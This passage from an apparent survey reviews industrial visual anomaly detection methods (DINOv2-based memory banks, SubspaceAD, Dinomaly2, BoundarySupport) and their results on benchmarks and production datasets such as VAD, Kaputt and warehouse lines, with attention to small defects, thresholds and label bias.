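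Detection results show the same pattern. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) gave its detector four good images of each VisA product. Image AUROC was 94.1% with the average of layers 22 to 28, 91.9% with the last seven layers and 89.3% with the last layer alone. On MVTec AD, the same choices changed AUROC by less than one point, so someone who tuned a detector on that dataset might think the choice of layer hardly matters.

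Using features from too early in the network causes the opposite problem. *Cross-Encoder Anchor Refinement for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the finest features preserve the detail of small defects but can also react to normal texture, such as the harmless speckle on a pill. Combining fine and coarse features worked best. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025), layer 10 of a DINOv3 network gave the best overall results, and layers 6 and 12 were worse. The best depth varies with the network and the detector.

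Wang's detector uses the lost detail as a signal. Small networks learn from good images to predict a patch's feature $f_t$ at layer 7 or 14 from its feature $f_s$ at one of the last three layers, or at layer 1. The anomaly score is based on the prediction error,

$$1-\cos\big(g(f_s),f_t\big),$$

where $g$ is the small network. If the late feature barely registers a crack, the prediction describes an intact surface, but the middle feature still contains the crack, so the error is large.

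When Wang moved the targets out of the middle layers, average AUROC on four products fell by 5.2 points, from 99.0% to 93.9%. This drop exaggerates the harm from using late layers, because this version also had half as many predictors and two of its four targets were layers 1 and 2. In a more controlled test on two VisA products, replacing layer 14 with layer 20 as a target lowered the score by 0.9 points.

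The network can also lose detail before its first layer, when it cuts the image into patches. At 448 × 448 pixels, DINOv2 normally produces a grid of 32 × 32 patches. Wang let the patches overlap, starting a new one every eight pixels, which gives a 56 × 56 grid. On six Real-IAD products, this raised average AUROC from 90.2% to 93.5%. As in the resolution experiments, the benefit of more patches outweighed the extra chances of a false alarm.

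Newer features aren't always better. When Lendering and colleagues replaced the largest DINOv2 with a DINOv3 network about six times its size, AUROC with four good images fell from 98.0% to 97.4% on MVTec AD and was almost unchanged on VisA. But they used layers 22 to 28 of both networks, which may not be the best layers of DINOv3. On battery electrodes, *LIBAD* (2026) found DINOv3 better than DINOv2 with all four detectors tested. Pretraining on industrial images may also help. *ADPretrain* (2025) shows examples in which PatchCore raises fewer false alarms with features pretrained this way.

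### A memory bank, a flat surface or a reconstruction

Given the same features, a detector still needs some way to represent what is normal. AnomalyDINO keeps a memory bank, as PatchCore does. SubspaceAD replaces the bank with principal component analysis (PCA):

1. Average each patch's features over layers 22 to 28 to get a vector $x$ of 1,536 numbers.
2. Compute the mean $\mu$ of these vectors over the good images and the directions in which they vary most. Keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance and put them in the columns of a matrix $C$.
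3. Score each test patch by the squared length of what the directions can't explain:
$$S(x)=\lVert (x-\mu)-CC^T(x-\mu)\rVert^2.$$
4. Average the highest 1% of patch scores to get the image's score.

Step 4 dilutes small defects because it averages 23 patch scores, and a defect that fills two of an image's 2,304 patches supplies at most two of them. Step 3, like any PCA score, misses changes along the directions that PCA keeps.

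When Lendering and colleagues kept all directions, AUROC fell below 50%. They say this confirms that defects lie mostly outside the normal directions, but the experiment can't show where defects lie, because keeping every direction makes the score zero for any patch, apart from rounding errors. Better evidence for their claim is that the detector works well and that its results hardly change when it keeps 95% of the variance instead of 99%.

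With one good image per product, SubspaceAD's image AUROC was 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA, compared with 96.6% and 87.4% for AnomalyDINO. The lead mostly disappeared when both detectors used all the training images. SubspaceAD then scored 99.2% on MVTec AD and 98.2% on VisA, compared with 99.5% and 97.6% for AnomalyDINO. A factory that can photograph thousands of good pills is closer to this second comparison, but it might still prefer SubspaceAD because the fitted model typically takes up less than a megabyte, while AnomalyDINO stores around a million vectors for each VisA product.

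SubspaceAD performs poorly when parts are missing. When a transistor is absent, the bare circuit board underneath can look like normal background, and AU-PRO on transistors was only 68.9% with one good image. It also performs poorly on products whose good examples vary a lot. On one type of macaroni, the image AUROC was 80.4%, which Lendering and colleagues attribute partly to this variation and partly to shadows and debris that resemble defects.

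They also add rotated copies of the good images to the training data, except for transistors, because a rotated transistor is a defect. When they rotated the transistors too, AUROC fell from 96.6% to 89.1%. This is the same trade-off as with the lamp and the stain.

*Dinomaly* (2024) represents normality by reconstruction. A decoder learns to reproduce the features of DINOv2's eight middle layers from a compressed summary. Its successor, described by Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, usually trains a single network on all the products in a dataset. That makes the decoder more likely to reproduce defects too, so most of the design makes its job harder:

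- Random deletion of values in the summary during training, so that the decoder learns to fill gaps with normal patterns.
- A form of attention that spreads over the whole image, which makes it harder to copy a patch from its own position.
- A looser target. The decoder reproduces the sums of two groups of layers instead of each layer, and training puts less weight on patches it already reproduces well.
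- Subtraction of a feature that describes the whole image, because a texture that is normal on one product may be a defect on another.

Together, these measures raised image AUROC on VisA from 96.2% to 98.9%, but they can't restore detail that the frozen layers have lost. Wang points out that a layer that doesn't respond to a defect will produce almost no error at that spot, however badly the decoder handles defects in general.

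The table compares image AUROCs in percent. It includes a memory bank of DINOv2 features, which *What Remains Normal?* (Chae, Wang and Qin, 2026) uses as a baseline. PatchCore is the only detector in the table with older features.

| Detector | Representation of normality | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Memory bank | 99.1 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
| AnomalyDINO | Memory bank | 99.5 | 97.6 | – |
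| Chae and colleagues' baseline | Memory bank | 99.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| SubspaceAD | Linear subspace | 99.2 | 98.2 | – |
| Dinomaly2, large | Reconstruction | 99.9 | 99.3 | 92.1 |
| FATE | Prediction between layers | 99.8 | 99.4 | 94.3 |

The choice between a bank, a subspace and a decoder seems to matter less than the features. On VisA, all the newer detectors score within two points of one another, and the lowest is more than three points above PatchCore. However, small gaps mean little because image sizes and other settings differ between the papers. Wang reports a lead of 2.3 points over Dinomaly on Real-IAD, which puts Dinomaly at about 92.0%. Chae and colleagues' own version of Dinomaly reached 94.3% on the same dataset, the same as FATE, so the difference in set-up changed Dinomaly's score by as much as the improvement Wang claims.

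### Why intact patches beside a defect look abnormal

Images of good products don't contain every kind of normal patch that a detector will process, a problem Chae and colleagues examined. A defective pill also has intact patches, and the network may give them features that don't occur on a good pill.

The reason lies in how a vision transformer works. In simplified form, each layer replaces the feature $f_p$ of patch $p$ with

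$$f_p+\sum_q a_{pq}v_q,$$

where $v_q$ is information from patch $q$ and the weights $a_{pq}$ depend on how well the features of the two patches match. If a crack runs through patch $q$, both $v_q$ and the weights change. The feature of patch $p$ then changes too, even if every pixel in it is the same as before. A memory bank built from good pills contains plenty of intact surface surrounded by intact surface, but no intact surface next to a crack. Patches beside the crack therefore get high scores, and the defect appears with a halo of false alarms.

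The halo can be much larger than a small defect. A defect that fills one patch has 12 neighbours within a distance of two patches, while a square defect of 100 patches has 84. If the detector flagged the defect and all these neighbours, precision would be 8% for the small defect and 54% for the large one.

To measure the effect, Chae and colleagues built two memory banks of the same size. They selected the first from patches of good MVTec AD images only. For the second, they added to the candidates patches labeled normal in defective images. They tested both banks on the same images, none of which had supplied patches. The extra candidates raised pixel average precision (P-AP) from 73.34% to 76.95%. A bank about 5% larger reached 76.96%, so the benefit came from which patches the bank held rather than how many.

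Patches within two positions of a defect were enough to produce 94.7% of the gain. They are rare, but the selection method favours vectors far from those already chosen. On leather, they made up 0.23% of the candidates but 2.68% of the stored patches.

The gain varied widely between products. P-AP rose by 15.6 points on leather and 13.1 on tiles, and these two textures account for more than half of the average gain. The median product gained 2.7 points, and P-AP fell slightly on capsules.

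The improvement could come from labels that outline defects too tightly. The "normal" patches next to the defects would then contain bits of defect, and storing those bits would make the detector's output match the labels. Chae and colleagues tested this on leather and tiles by painting over each defect and a seven-pixel margin around it before computing the features. The gain shrank to 11.7 points on leather and 6.1 on tiles, so leftover bits of visible defect can't explain the whole improvement.

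They also took patches from beside one type of defect and tested on the other types. Patches from beside cuts in leather raised P-AP by 7.7 points. On tiles, patches from beside cracks added only 0.8 points, and patches from beside glue strips added 1.5. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on having seen the same type of defect before, which a factory can't count on.

### BoundarySupport: making such patches from good images

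A factory with no defective pills can't collect these patches directly, so Chae and colleagues create similar ones. Their method, BoundarySupport, works as follows:

1. Insert an artificial defect into a good image with CutPaste, an NSA-style blend or a local distortion.
2. Compare the image with the original and exclude every patch that the insertion covers or in which a pixel has noticeably changed.
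3. Of the remaining patches, keep those within two positions of the insertion. Their pixels are practically the same as before, but the network computes their features with the artificial defect in view.
4. For a memory bank, pick the patches that looked ordinary in the original image and whose features moved furthest from the bank. Add them to the candidates and select a bank of the usual size. For a reconstruction detector, train the decoder to reproduce the altered features at the kept positions as well.

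Here the artificial defect only changes the surroundings, and the detector learns from the intact patches around it.

Two controls support this explanation. In the one for the memory bank, Chae and colleagues kept the selected positions but stored the features from the original image instead of the altered one. P-AP on MVTec AD was 73.4%, no better than without the method, compared with 75.6% for the altered features. The altered features did better on 26 of the 27 products in MVTec AD and VisA.

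For reconstruction, they showed the decoder the altered image but trained it to produce the original features at the kept positions. P-AP on MVTec AD fell to 61.8%, seven points below the ordinary detector, while training on the altered features raised it to 73.9%. The drop makes sense because a decoder that ignores the defect's effect on neighbouring positions will produce large errors there.

The check in step 2 also matters. When Chae and colleagues excluded only the patches under the intended insertion, but not the others that blending had changed, the gain for reconstruction on MVTec AD fell from 4.9 points to 0.7. On VisA, a gain of 2.1 points became a loss of 2.4.

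The next table shows the full method's effect, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector and dataset | P-AP | Change in image AUROC | Change in AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bank, MVTec AD | 73.4 → 75.6 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
| Memory bank, VisA | 52.2 → 54.1 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Memory bank, Real-IAD | 52.0 → 53.8 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Reconstruction, MVTec AD | 69.0 → 74.0 | −0.08 | +0.55 |
| Reconstruction, VisA | 50.9 → 53.2 | +0.05 | +0.21 |
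| Reconstruction, Real-IAD | 49.5 → 53.7 | −0.52 | +0.16 |

P-AP rises in every row, but image AUROC barely changes and falls in four of the six. On MVTec AD, image AUROC was already almost at its maximum. On Real-IAD, it could have risen by five or six points, but it fell with both detectors. BoundarySupport therefore outlines defects with fewer false alarms around them, but there is no evidence that it finds defects the detector used to miss.

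It might even cause a few more misses. With the memory bank on MVTec AD, the scores of normal patches beside defects fell, as intended, but the scores of the defects fell more, and patches on good products scored slightly higher. These shifts were tiny. With reconstruction on Real-IAD, the average defect score fell by 2.5 points on a scale of 100, while the 99th percentile of normal scores fell by only 1.1. A drop of that size may cause the detector to miss a faint defect that had scored just above the threshold.

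Chae and colleagues tested only medium-sized DINOv2 networks, so the size of the effect with other features is unknown. A factory that does have labelled defective pills could add the intact patches from those pills directly to the bank. Using the defective patches as references is harder. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Normal-Abnormal Guided Generalist Anomaly Detection* that simply comparing test patches with stored normal and defective patches caused false alarms, and they trained a network to make the comparison instead.

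### How much of the gap remains for small defects

Real-IAD, which has many small defects, gives the best idea of progress. At about 256 pixels, PatchCore's image AUROC was 89.4% and FATE's was 92.2%. At 448 pixels, FATE reached 94.3%. In the bell-curve model used earlier, going from 89.4% to 94.3% raises PG2 from about 39% to 57%, but the factory would still have to set aside more than four in ten good parts.

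Some individual results are also very weak despite the averages. On Real-IAD's end caps, Chae and colleagues' memory bank had a pixel AUROC of 99.4% and an AU-PRO of 98.0%, but a P-AP of only 14.1%. On the macaroni that was also difficult for SubspaceAD, P-AP was 20.9%. BoundarySupport raised each P-AP by less than one point, although halos should reduce precision most when defects are small. Perhaps a tiny defect has little effect on the features around it, and the false alarms come from somewhere else.

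Better features haven't made up for low resolution either. On the three Real-IAD products that Zhang, Xu and Zhou used in their resolution experiments, FATE's AUROC averaged 91.9% at 448 pixels. PatchCore, with older features, had reached 91.4% at 512 pixels and 98.4% at 2,048. The set-ups differ, so the half-point gap between FATE and PatchCore at low resolution isn't meaningful, but the lead of more than six points for the larger images is hard to attribute to set-up alone. For these products, a factory would probably gain more from not shrinking its images than from changing the network.

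## Evidence from production lines and warehouses

For MVTec AD and VisA, researchers damaged good products by hand to get a useful variety of defects, but accidental factory defects may look different. Baitieva and colleagues, at the car-parts manufacturer Valeo and at Intel, tested detectors on nine datasets, six of which they class as having real-world defects.

Baitieva and colleagues trained each detector for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training images) and never used test images to decide when to stop. Many earlier papers reported results from the epoch with the best test score, which a factory can't do because it has no labels for future parts. Baitieva and colleagues also kept the edges of the images. Cropping them can improve a benchmark score by removing false alarms, but it would hide any defect near the edge.

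### What an inspector would have to check

VAD has 5,000 images of a single product. Suppose a line makes 1,000 of these parts, 10 of them defective, and the factory sets the detector's threshold to let through 2% of defective parts. The last column of the table gives the number of good parts that the detector would still send to an inspector.

| Detector | AUROC on VAD | PG2 on VAD | Good parts to check, per 1,000 made |
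|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0 | 16.5 | 827 |
| MMR | 87.6 | 27.6 | 717 |
| Reverse distillation | 84.7 | 20.1 | 791 |
| MSFlow | 84.4 | 26.6 | 727 |
| CSFlow | 82.2 | 17.1 | 821 |
| GLASS | 79.2 | 10.3 | 888 |
| SimpleNet | 69.7 | 5.3 | 938 |
| DRAEM | 57.7 | 1.8 | 972 |

With PatchCore, the inspector would check about 837 of the 1,000 parts, including nearly all the defective ones, and would find one defect in every 85 parts checked. MMR has a slightly lower AUROC, but the inspector would check 110 fewer parts with it. GLASS, which is almost perfect on MVTec AD, would save the inspector very little work. It did better on SensumSODF, a dataset of real pharmaceutical pills, where its PG2 of 54.7% was the highest of the eight detectors, but an inspector would still have to check nearly half of the good pills.

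PG2 is a stricter standard than human inspectors meet. According to earlier research that Baitieva and colleagues cite, operators can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. At that rate, an inspector would overlook two or three of the 10 defective parts in the example, while a detector that met PG2 would let through only one defective part in every 5,000 parts made. A factory might therefore prefer a higher threshold. When Baitieva and colleagues allowed false alarms on 2% of good parts, PatchCore found 66.5% of the defective ones, averaged over VAD, BTAD and part of Real-IAD. At those rates, the inspector would receive about 20 good parts and six or seven defective ones per thousand, but three or four defective parts would go undetected.

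PG2 is also very sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the parts labelled defective look perfect in the photographs, because the defect faces away from the camera or somebody mislabelled the part. To let through only 2% of the parts labelled defective, an otherwise perfect detector would have to flag three in five of these perfect-looking parts. It couldn't tell them from good parts, so it would flag about three in five good parts too, and PG2 would be about 40%. A low PG2 on production data can therefore come from faint defects, invisible defects or bad labels. VAD doesn't include outlines of its defects, so Baitieva and colleagues couldn't compare detection rates for small and large ones.

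### Changed conditions and mislabelled parts

Baitieva and colleagues imitated changes on a production line by altering each test image in one or two random ways, including blur, shadows, small rotations and brightness changes of up to 50%. PatchCore's average PG2 fell from 40.9% to 14.2%, and reverse distillation's fell from 44.7% to 2.0%. Reverse distillation's AUROC dropped to 48.6%, no better than guessing.

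The losses were much smaller under AeBAD's real changes of background, lighting and viewpoint, where PatchCore lost 1.6 points of AUROC and reverse distillation lost 3.7. The computer-made changes are probably harsher partly because they vary from image to image. A good part in deep shadow is ranked against a defective part in almost normal light, whereas a new lamp would affect both.

Baitieva and colleagues point out that most of these detectors could also detect such drift. If every pill's anomaly score jumps overnight, a change in the lamp is a more likely cause than a change in the pills. But a worn press that leaves the same faint mark on every pill could also raise all the scores, so someone would still have to inspect the pills.

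Inspectors' mistakes can also let defective images into the training set. Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the good training images with defective ones. At 16%, PatchCore's average AUROC on three datasets fell from 89.2% to 84.7% and SimpleNet's from 80.4% to 68.8%. InReaCh, which is designed to discard suspicious training images, was hardly affected, but its AUROC of 78.5% was still lower than PatchCore's.

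PatchCore found 87.1% of defective parts at a false-alarm rate of 2% when 4% of its training images showed defects, compared with 56.9% when it trained on the original images. This is hard to explain, and Baitieva and colleagues say it needs more investigation. They took the defective training images from the test set, so the two figures come from different test sets, but that alone seems unlikely to account for a 30-point difference.

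The experiment may understate how much the detection of faint defects suffers. If 1% of parts are defective and inspectors miss a quarter of them, only about 0.25% of the "good" training images will show a defect, far less than in the experiment. But these will mostly be defects that people find hard to see, whereas Baitieva and colleagues chose defects at random. Once PatchCore has stored a patch with a hairline crack as normal, similar cracks will get low anomaly scores. The overall AUROC would barely change if such cracks were rare.

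### Do known defects help?

VAD also includes 1,000 defective images for training, far more than the ten or so used in most studies of supervised anomaly detection. DRA and DevNet, which train on both good and defective images, gained little from them. DevNet reached an AUROC of 89.0% and DRA 88.6%, about one percentage point above PatchCore. DevNet's PG2 was 12.5% and DRA's was 21.3%, both below the 27.6% of MMR, which was trained without defective images.

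This is weak evidence against training on known defects in general. DRA used a smaller pretrained network than PatchCore because its software didn't support the larger one. Baitieva and colleagues also suggest that the artificial anomalies some of these methods add may not resemble the real defects.

Known defects were more useful for deciding when to stop training. Baitieva and colleagues set aside 10% of VAD's training images, good and defective, as a validation set. Using it, they stopped training SimpleNet after 12 epochs instead of 160, and its AUROC rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. Reverse distillation gained 2.2 points. SimpleNet's poor result in the table is thus partly due to training for too long. The gain also suggests how much a paper could inflate its results by choosing the best epoch on the test set.

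To avoid tuning the detector to known defects, Baitieva and colleagues propose validating it on only one defect type at a time and keeping the other types for an independent test.

### Amazon's warehouse items

A factory can photograph the same product thousands of times, but an online retailer's warehouse handles millions of products, many of which pass the camera only a few times. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 238,421 images of 48,376 different items from Amazon's warehouses.

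The dataset has 100,267 labelled images, of which 29,316 show defects such as tears, dents, spills and missing units. Each item lies in a tray under a fixed camera and constant lighting, but its position is random. Three people labelled each image independently, and the majority decided whether it showed no defect, a minor one or a major one. Every labelled image comes with one to three reference images of the same item, nearly all free of defects. No item appears in both the training and test sets.

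| System | Trained on labelled defects? | AUROC | Defects found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Yes | 94.3 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 88.4 | 30.0 |
| PatchCore, network trained on defects | Yes | 60.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | No | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| CLIP | No | 56.1 | 1.5 |
| PatchCore | No | 54.7 | 2.2 |

Among systems that hadn't trained on the labelled defects, none scored above an AUROC of 56.96%. These included vision-language models, which process images and text, and detectors that learn from normal images. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, PatchCore found 2.2% of the defects, while random guessing would find about 1%.

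The ordinary classifiers did far better, probably because a tear in one cardboard box looks much like a tear in another. Their training data included about 25,000 images of defects, about 25 times as many as DRA and DevNet had for VAD. When only 1% of the training images showed defects, the transformer's AUROC fell to 74.4%, still well above PatchCore's. But Höfer and colleagues report that even the fully trained classifiers had trouble with subtle defects, and the best one missed four in ten defects at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

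PatchCore fails here largely because three images can't cover the normal appearance of most items. A plastic bag of rice, for example, creases differently every time somebody puts it down. The memory bank contains patches from only three sets of creases, and a new crease may be far from all of them, just as a tear would be. As a rough model, each of four good bags is equally likely to have the largest crease, so a new bag has a larger crease than all three reference bags one time in four. With 240 reference images, about as many as MVTec AD has per product, this would happen only one time in 241. A different pose adds to the problem, because if the reference images show the front of a box and the new image shows the back, nearly the whole surface is new.

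Giving reference images to a trained classifier didn't help either. When Höfer and colleagues averaged its features over the new image and the references, AUROC fell from 92.5% to 84.3%. They think the averaging made learning harder, so references might still help with a better way of comparing images.

The vision-language results are out of date because they come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Höfer and colleagues also gave it images of only 512 × 512 pixels to save computing power. They trained ResNet-50 at 1,024 × 1,024 because early tests had shown that shrinking the images could erase small defects. The figure of 57.0% is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with full-size images.

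VAND 4.0 offered a newer test in April and May 2026, with a track on an extended dataset called Kaputt 2 and a separate prize for off-the-shelf vision-language models. In the post *Defect Detection Gets Real*, Guerrero (2026) writes that the teams pushed the state of the art further than before and names Xian Tao's entry as the best performer, but gives no scores. Guerrero works for Voxel51, which sponsored one of the prizes, so the claim can't replace a measured result. Guerrero also quotes the 56.96% from the original dataset but doesn't mention that a classifier trained on labelled defects had reached 94.3%.

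### Metal sleeves and grocery containers

Two master's theses from 2026 report tests of recent detectors on a new inspection task. For *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line*, Ashraf (2026) photographed small, polished steel sleeves with a cheap webcam and a ring light. The defects, such as scratches, dents and discolouration, covered about 0.08% of the image on average.

SimpleNet initially had an AUROC of 53%, although the same code scored at least 99.9% on three MVTec AD products. Ashraf raised SimpleNet's AUROC to 80%, mainly by adding altered copies of the training images and making training more stable. INP-Former had a lower AUROC, 76%, but outlined the defects much better, with an AU-PRO of 91% against SimpleNet's 74%.

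The test set had 53 defective images and only 10 good ones, so an AUROC of 80% has a standard error of about six points. The difference between the two detectors could easily be due to chance. SimpleNet's improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but the dataset had no separate validation set, so choosing settings based on these scores would inflate the final result.

Low resolution may explain some of the errors. Each image covers about five centimetres, and Ashraf shrank it to 288 × 288 pixels, or about 0.17 mm per pixel. One type of scratch near the sleeve's edge is about 0.2 mm wide, barely wider than a pixel. Ashraf recommends that the smallest defect span at least eight to ten pixels in the captured image.

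Jagt (2026), in *Anomaly Detection for Cluttered, Multi-Instance E-grocery Stock Containers*, tested a detector based on AnomalyDINO on images from a working warehouse line at the online grocer Picnic. The test set contained 2,996 images of normal containers and 1,657 of containers with problems such as leaks, open packets and wrong products. The detector compared each image with 30 normal images of the same product.

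On its own, this detector missed 177 problem images but flagged 1,414 normal ones. It often gave high anomaly scores to stickers, loose cardboard and the edges of packets. Jagt then lowered the scores along product edges and trained a small network to recognise harmless debris. A text reader also checked for the wrong product. The complete system flagged only 201 normal images but missed 646 problem images.

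The test set contains a much higher share of problems than a normal day's work would. If 10 of every 1,000 containers had a problem and error rates stayed the same, the complete system would raise about 66 false alarms per 1,000 containers and find about six of the problems, compared with 467 false alarms and about nine problems found for the other system. About 8% of the complete system's alarms would then be correct, down from 83% in the test.

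Some of the extra misses were faint or ambiguous defects. Jagt reports that lowering the scores at edges could hide small tears there, and that spilled rice or salt could be mistaken for harmless debris. The complete system found only 28% of the problems with fresh produce, where spoilage is often small and partly hidden by plastic. Removing false alarms also removed some evidence of real defects, as it did with corrections for a new lamp. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses, so these two sets of results don't establish how much better the filters are than a higher threshold.

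### When a deviation counts as a defect

Whether a deviation counts as a defect depends on the factory's specification. The factory rejects metal sleeves with marks on them, even though the marks don't affect how the part works. Some of the "good" training images contain faint scratches within the production tolerance, so the detector has to accept some scratches and reject others that may look almost the same.

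Ashraf recommends keeping borderline parts, such as acceptable ones with faint scratches, out of the training set because they make the detector more tolerant of real defects. That would probably improve detection, but the detector would also be more likely to flag these acceptable parts, which the line will keep producing. A factory would have to choose between rechecking them and tightening its specification.

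Höfer and colleagues describe a warehouse multipack whose units are all present but in disorder, which is acceptable even though it looks different from the reference image. Their "minor" category covers items that aren't pristine but may still be good enough to sell. Annotators of the factory photographs in *Prototype-Guided Dynamic Domain Modulation and a Large-Scale Multi-SKU Benchmark for Shampoo Bottle* (2026) mark a folded label as a defect but are instructed not to infer a defect from a bottle's colour or general appearance alone.

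### Setting a threshold with few known defects

A factory with thousands of good pills and 20 cracked ones can choose a threshold as follows:

1. Hold back good pills from several days and production batches, and compute their scores.
2. Decide how many good pills the inspectors can recheck. If they can handle 50 in every 1,000, put the threshold at the score that 95% of the good pills stay below.
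3. Run the 20 cracked pills through the detector and count the misses, separately for each type of crack.
4. Fix the threshold, then test it on new pills that played no part in the choice.

Jagt followed the last rule by fixing the thresholds before the main test. If thresholds aren't fixed beforehand, one that happens to suit the 20 cracks will look better than it is.

Step 2 controls the workload but doesn't measure how many cracks the detector misses, and 20 examples are too few to estimate that precisely. If the detector finds all 20, the factory can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 14% of similar cracks. To be equally confident that it misses no more than 2%, the factory would need to test it on 149 cracked pills without a miss.

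A supplier's accuracy figure can't replace counts of missed defects and false alarms. On a line where 1% of pills are defective, a system that passes every pill is 99% accurate. A useful claim would give the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the same threshold and describe the defects in the test.

### Defects missing from the records

The calculation also assumes that the 20 cracks are a fair sample of those the factory produces. They probably aren't, because its records include only the cracks that somebody noticed. Suppose the factory makes 80 pills with obvious cracks and 20 with faint ones. If inspectors find all the obvious cracks but only five of the faint ones, the records will contain 85 cracked pills. A detector that finds every obvious crack and one in five faint ones will miss four of those 85, or about 5%, but 16% of all the cracked pills.

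Kaputt has a similar bias. Höfer and colleagues started with items that warehouse staff had flagged, then trained a classifier on the labelled images and used it to search for more candidates. This is a sensible way to find rare defects, but the classifier is also less likely to find kinds of defect that the staff overlook. Annotators can miss defects too. In one example, a packet of detergent looks intact, and only powder on the tray beside it reveals a leak.

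Severity labels don't identify subtle defects. Spills in Kaputt usually count as major because they damage the product, even when little of the spill is visible. VAD's labels only separate good parts from defective ones. To measure how well a detector finds subtle defects, researchers would also need to record each defect's size and contrast, or how often people miss it.

The four studies with test results all used stored images that people had already labelled. None re-examined parts that a working detector had passed, or followed those parts to the customer. If a factory's records list 10 defective parts per thousand, the line may have made 15, and any test set built from those records would also miss the other five.
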